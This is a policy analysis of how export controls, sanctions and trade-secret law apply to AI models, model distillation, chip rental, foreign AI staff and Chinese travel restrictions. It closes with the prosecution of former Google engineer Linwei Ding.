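The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but its sanctions powers may not suit remote access any better than export controls do. The sanctions statute bars restrictions on "informational materials", which arguably include a language model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

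### Distillation

The best argument for treating access as a transfer is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A laboratory picks a skill, such as debugging code, and sends a strong model a very large number of tasks that require it. It keeps the good answers, preferably those that include the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce the same text. That model picks up part of the skill without anyone working out how the stronger model acquired it. No weights cross a border, but the laboratory now has its own model with some of the original's abilities, and nobody can take it back.

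The NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) argued in a joint advisory in September that this happens on a large scale. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got past regional blocks through resellers known as "transfer stations" and through services that strip out user information, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

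One of the agencies' accusations is that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3, whose successor, K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models in early December. If they are right, some of the ability that the Commerce Department tried to keep from foreigners in June may now be in a model that anyone can download.

The section on DeepSeek has a problem with dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

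- Claude 3.7 in February 2025;
- the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews in the spring;
- Claude Sonnet 4 in May;
- Grok 4 in July;
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August;
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

DeepSeek published revised versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. Even so, the last three models on this list came out after the period when DeepSeek supposedly distilled them. The error matters most for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the original V3, and at most the four GPT-4 models on the agencies' list could have contributed to that version. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so nobody needs to evade a regional block to use it.

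Although these mistakes do not show that the campaigns never happened, and Anthropic had made similar accusations before, they are a reason to doubt that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of a 17-trillion-token training run. Distilled answers can be far more useful per token than ordinary web text, especially late in training, but a laboratory still needs chips and a capable model of its own to train on them.

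The legal argument based on distillation has become stronger since June. The Harvard Law Review essay treats distillation as a bare possibility, like reverse engineering object code, but evidence of organised campaigns makes that comparison less convincing. The argument supports a control on bulk querying by rival developers, however, while the June order covered every foreign user for a different reason. The agencies describe the campaigns as breaches of the companies' terms of use, not as unlicensed exports. They advise developers to look for accounts that run at maximum usage from the start, to make answers to suspected distillers subtly less useful, and to share what they find with each other and with cloud providers. A licence requirement would not deter customers who already hide their identity, though it might make resellers more careful.

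### Controlling access or controlling chips

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power that the June letter assumed it had. BIS could regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if that person knew or should have known that the access was remote. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill itself restricts nothing. BIS would have to choose which items, countries and uses to cover. The sponsors mainly have Chinese companies renting AI chips in mind, but the bill's definition of remote access looks broad enough to cover a hosted model as well.

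The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025). Freshfields reported at the end of July that the legislation was awaiting a Senate vote, and the tracker lists the House bill as being with the Senate banking committee. Both bills will lapse unless enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the House vote as a sign that BIS lacks authority over remote access today. The vote is some evidence of that, but Congress also legislates to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

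The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now limits who can rent advanced chips by controlling the export of the chips themselves. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export them if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The aim, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop such companies from avoiding the chip restrictions by renting in third countries. Everyone agrees that shipping a chip is an export, so BIS did not have to call the customer's use of it one.

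"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlled weights. The rule therefore covers computing services far smaller than those needed to train a leading model. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked sites.

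The rule also covers a data centre that buys chips for local customers and later takes on a Chinese one, because the EAR count a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can need its own licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

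When a model is hosted in the United States, BIS has no such export to attach conditions to. Neither the chips nor the weights have left the country, and a transfer in this sense can happen only abroad. BIS could attach conditions if Anthropic exported a copy of Fable 5 to a data centre in Dublin, but not if Anthropic served users in Dublin from Virginia. The November rule has the same gap for computing power. A data centre in Dublin needs a licence to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese company, but one in Virginia that rents out the same chips appears to fall outside the rule.

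The Remote Access Security Act could close both gaps. BIS would then have to decide which models need a licence and for which users. Developers would need a reliable way to identify those users, which Anthropic did not have on 12 June.

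## Know-how carried by people, and how violations are found

A laboratory that guards its weights and checks its users still loses know-how whenever an engineer resigns. Someone who has spent three years training large models knows in what order to feed in the data, how fast to adjust the parameters, and whether a sudden jump in the error points to faulty hardware or a bad batch of text. She also knows which designs failed. Suppose her team once ran 10,000 chips for a month on one of them, at a cost of about $14 million at two dollars per chip-hour. She can warn her next employer against that design in one sentence.

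The failed design is a secret she could email, but her judgement about the error is harder to pass on. Bromley and Maletta call this kind of judgement tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can rarely teach without something like an apprenticeship. Their examples come from nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb, and Soviet scientists still needed four years to detonate their own. Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked as a metallurgist for the uranium enrichment company URENCO in the Netherlands. He took centrifuge blueprints home to Pakistan and started an enrichment programme there, drawing also on his own experience and his contacts with clandestine suppliers. Bromley and Maletta conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined state but does not stop it.

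The delay is probably shorter in AI, because a team can repeat a small training experiment in an afternoon. Large training runs are harder to repeat after a failure, especially for a laboratory with few chips, so American chip controls make experienced engineers more valuable to Chinese companies.

### Technical assistance in Europe

Under Wassenaar's rules, technical assistance such as training is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item, the same test that applies to a blueprint. Teaching a foreign colleague to train a general language model probably needs no licence, because no listed item depends on it, but teaching him to improve a listed missile's guidance software probably does. The amount of detail can also matter. Bromley and Maletta report that the Netherlands controls a description given by phone only if the listener could reproduce the information from it.

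Until 2021, the EU's dual-use regulation covered technology shared orally only when it was described over the telephone. The EU had adopted the regulation as trade law, which could not govern the movement of people. Regulation 2021/821 added technical assistance in general. Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* quotes the definition, which ranges from repairs and testing to "transmission of working knowledge or skills". The rules apply to someone who advises a foreign client from inside the EU, an EU resident who travels abroad to give advice, and an EU resident who helps a visitor from outside the EU.

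The closest EU equivalent of a deemed export is technical assistance to a visitor, but the EU rule is much narrower. Under Article 8, the provider needs an authorisation only if the authorities have warned the provider that the listed items may be used for one of the purposes that trigger catch-all controls. A provider who knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether an authorisation is required.

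The University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* applies the article to laboratories that host foreign researchers. If a guest works on listed items and helps her home laboratory by videoconference, the university considers an authorisation or notification necessary. If the items are unlisted, as they would be in most AI research, it generally considers neither necessary unless a catch-all control applies.

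Some European states also screen people before they gain access. When Bromley and Maletta wrote in 2018, Britain required most foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to obtain a certificate before starting. France required clearance for work in protected laboratories, regardless of nationality. Dutch courts had ruled that screening students by nationality was discriminatory unless an international obligation, such as the UN sanctions on North Korea, required it.

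### A foreign engineer at an American laboratory

Under the American deemed-export rule, the need for a licence depends mainly on the item and the person's nationality, so a licence can be necessary even if nobody suspects a harmful use. For example, an American laboratory that wants to hire a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa must certify in the visa petition whether it needs an export licence to release technology to that person. Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026) warns that employers often overlook deemed exports, which can also arise with exchange visitors and foreign students on work placements.

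BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If Wen had become a Canadian citizen after leaving China, BIS would treat a release to her as an export to Canada. The State Department, whose separate rules (ITAR) cover military technology, would also consider her earlier citizenship.

If Wen becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the deemed-export rule no longer applies to her, and the laboratory can show her whatever it may show an American colleague. But she also becomes a "US person" under the EAR, so she would need a licence to support certain advanced chip factories in China.

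Until then, what she may see depends on the material:

- **Source code.** Ordinary training code is not on the control list, so she can normally read it. Code or design information that is "required" for a listed high-performance computer may need a licence.
- **Weights.** No list entry has covered them since the removal of 4E091, but an is-informed letter could impose a requirement overnight, as happened at Anthropic in June.
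- **Published research.** She can read and discuss papers and published weights freely. US law also exempts research that a team intends to publish and has not agreed to restrict, so she could help develop a new training method before the paper appears. If the laboratory means to keep the method secret, that exemption is unavailable.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that unreleased models usually have fewer safeguards than the public versions, so if a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, the risk of an unauthorized transfer is greater with unreleased models. Someone testing whether one of them can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may receive controlled technology simply by doing her job.

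If Wen's role does need a licence, the laboratory submits an individual application with her résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that she will pass the technology on. BIS published new guidelines for these applications in September 2024. Last (2024) describes them as written mainly for employers but also covering foreign students. Wen must stay away from the controlled work while she waits for a decision, and BIS can attach conditions to an approval. Licence exceptions cover some releases to citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The State Department has a policy of refusing licences to share information on the military list with them.

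### The dispute over foreign staff

Some American officials have wanted to go much further. According to Just Security, The Information reported that the administration had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether. The June 2026 executive order omitted the idea after the industry objected.

The case for tighter rules is that an employee with legitimate access can steal secrets without breaking in. A foreign government can also pressure an employee whose family lives under its control. Prosecutors act after a theft, when the secret may already be abroad, whereas a licence requirement applies before the employee sees anything.

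The harm would be great because so many of the people who build American models come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a talent tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. China actively recruits researchers, so some of the people American laboratories turned away would probably join Chinese rivals.

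These numbers don't show how many people a ban would affect. The 70 per cent includes naturalised citizens and permanent residents, who are outside the deemed-export rule, as well as Americans who studied abroad. Just Security also reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. That can hardly be true of the whole field, since so many of them work in China, so the figure presumably refers to a select group.

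A ban also makes sense only if nationality reliably predicts who will leak. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology for detecting missile launches. He is a citizen of both the United States and China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The deemed-export rule does not apply to American citizens, so it would not have kept him from the files.

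Just Security proposes instead that laboratories vet people according to the damage they could do. For most staff, laboratories would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny. Laboratories might still have to bar Chinese citizens from tests designed to produce weapons information, but not from access to models in general.

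This would have less effect on recruitment than a ban, but it may depend on nationality more than Just Security hopes. The review of contacts draws on a State Department rule that counts regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents and visits them in China every year meets both criteria. Much would depend on whether reviewers distinguished family from business partners and officials.

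Another difficulty is that California law requires an employer that commissions an outside background investigation to tell the candidate and provide a copy of the report on request, and counter-intelligence investigators do not want to share their findings with candidates. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help the government may give AI companies. Officials could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation, but a rejected engineer would then have little information with which to challenge it.

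### China's controls on technology and staff

China's published rules also cover know-how. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe the Export Control Law of 2020 as a shift from non-proliferation towards economic statecraft. In their translation, the law's definition of export controls includes "the provision of related services to foreign entities and individuals".

A separate catalogue lists technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to it. ByteDance then needed official permission to transfer TikTok's algorithm to a foreign buyer. Like 4E091, the entry names the technology directly, so the "required" test does not apply. The entry is also very broad, since even a small online shop may use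 this kind of technology.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published new rules on leaving and entering the country in July 2026, which took effect on 15 September. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reports that officials can stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving if the breach may endanger China's industrial or technological security. On that description, the rule punishes a breach and does not require every AI engineer to get permission before travelling abroad.

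In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Bloomberg has since reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to go abroad. On 28 September 2026 it added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. According to 黃's account of the report, this is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether the same rule applies to every family.

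Companies may also find it hard to leave China. Manus, a developer of AI agents, was founded in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the government eventually made Meta undo the purchase.

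Requiring travel approval can keep tacit knowledge in the country without anyone having to classify it, which no control list can do. But Bloomberg has raised the possibility that it also encourages people to leave before they become important enough to need permission. If so, China could lose some of its most ambitious researchers early in their careers.

### Finding a transfer without a customs record

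Customs officers do not see these transfers, so enforcement depends heavily on the companies and universities where they begin. Héau and Brockmann examined the problem for SIPRI in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (2024), using cases involving missile technology. They classify types of violation and include cases in which a violation was only a risk. One challenge they identify is that aerospace companies and their global suppliers increasingly rely on intangible transfers, which have become easier to make.

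That difficulty carries over to AI, where laboratories share files with cloud providers, outside testers and staff in several countries. Other lessons from missiles are less useful. A missile programme also needs engines and materials, which may leave a customs record even when the drawings do not. Missile technology also has a detailed control list, so an investigator who finds a suspicious email can check whether its contents needed a licence. The same check on AI know-how would usually show that no licence was needed.

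Companies that handle controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. BIS expects the plan to cover physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Access logs record who opened a file, when, and how much they copied. Just Security argues that AI laboratories should also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a stored file. Good logs also help a company report a violation it discovers, and BIS may reduce the penalty if the company reports voluntarily.

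Government audits depend on the same records. British inspectors regularly visit companies with open licences, which cover many exports at once. But an auditor may not be able to tell whether a company has falsified its logs. Bromley and Maletta report that Dutch customs officials worried about this with data stored in the cloud. A conversation leaves no log, so investigators need a tip from a colleague or some other trace, such as travel records or a new company registered in the engineer's name. Once they have a suspect, digital forensics can show which files he copied and whether he tried to hide it.

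### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

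Google's monitoring missed the thefts for months. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. When Google questioned him about a later upload in December 2023, he assured the company that he had deleted the files. Google searched its older logs and found the main thefts only after it learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing.

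Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, not with exporting without a licence. To prove theft, they had to show that the information was valuable and secret, and that Ding knowingly took it for someone else's benefit. They did not have to match each document to an entry on the control list. For economic espionage, they also had to show that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would.

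In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, as The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he offered to help China gain internationally competitive computing power. But wanting to profit from a national priority was not enough to prove espionage, and the judge found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that he meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

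On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus a day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department used a law against trade-secret theft to sanction his company, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related funds. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them.

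Gong's case also ended in a trade-secret conviction, although export controls were designed for technology like missile detection. He pleaded guilty to one count and received a 46-month sentence. Trade-secret law is evidently a practical substitute for export controls when someone steals files, but it protects the owner's interests, which may differ from the government's. If Google had chosen to share the same documents with a Chinese partner, there would have been no theft, and only export law could have stopped the transfer. Neither law does much to stop an engineer who copies nothing and applies her general skill at a new company. That skill is not a trade secret, and she does not need a licence to take it abroad unless it relates to a listed item or a prohibited use.
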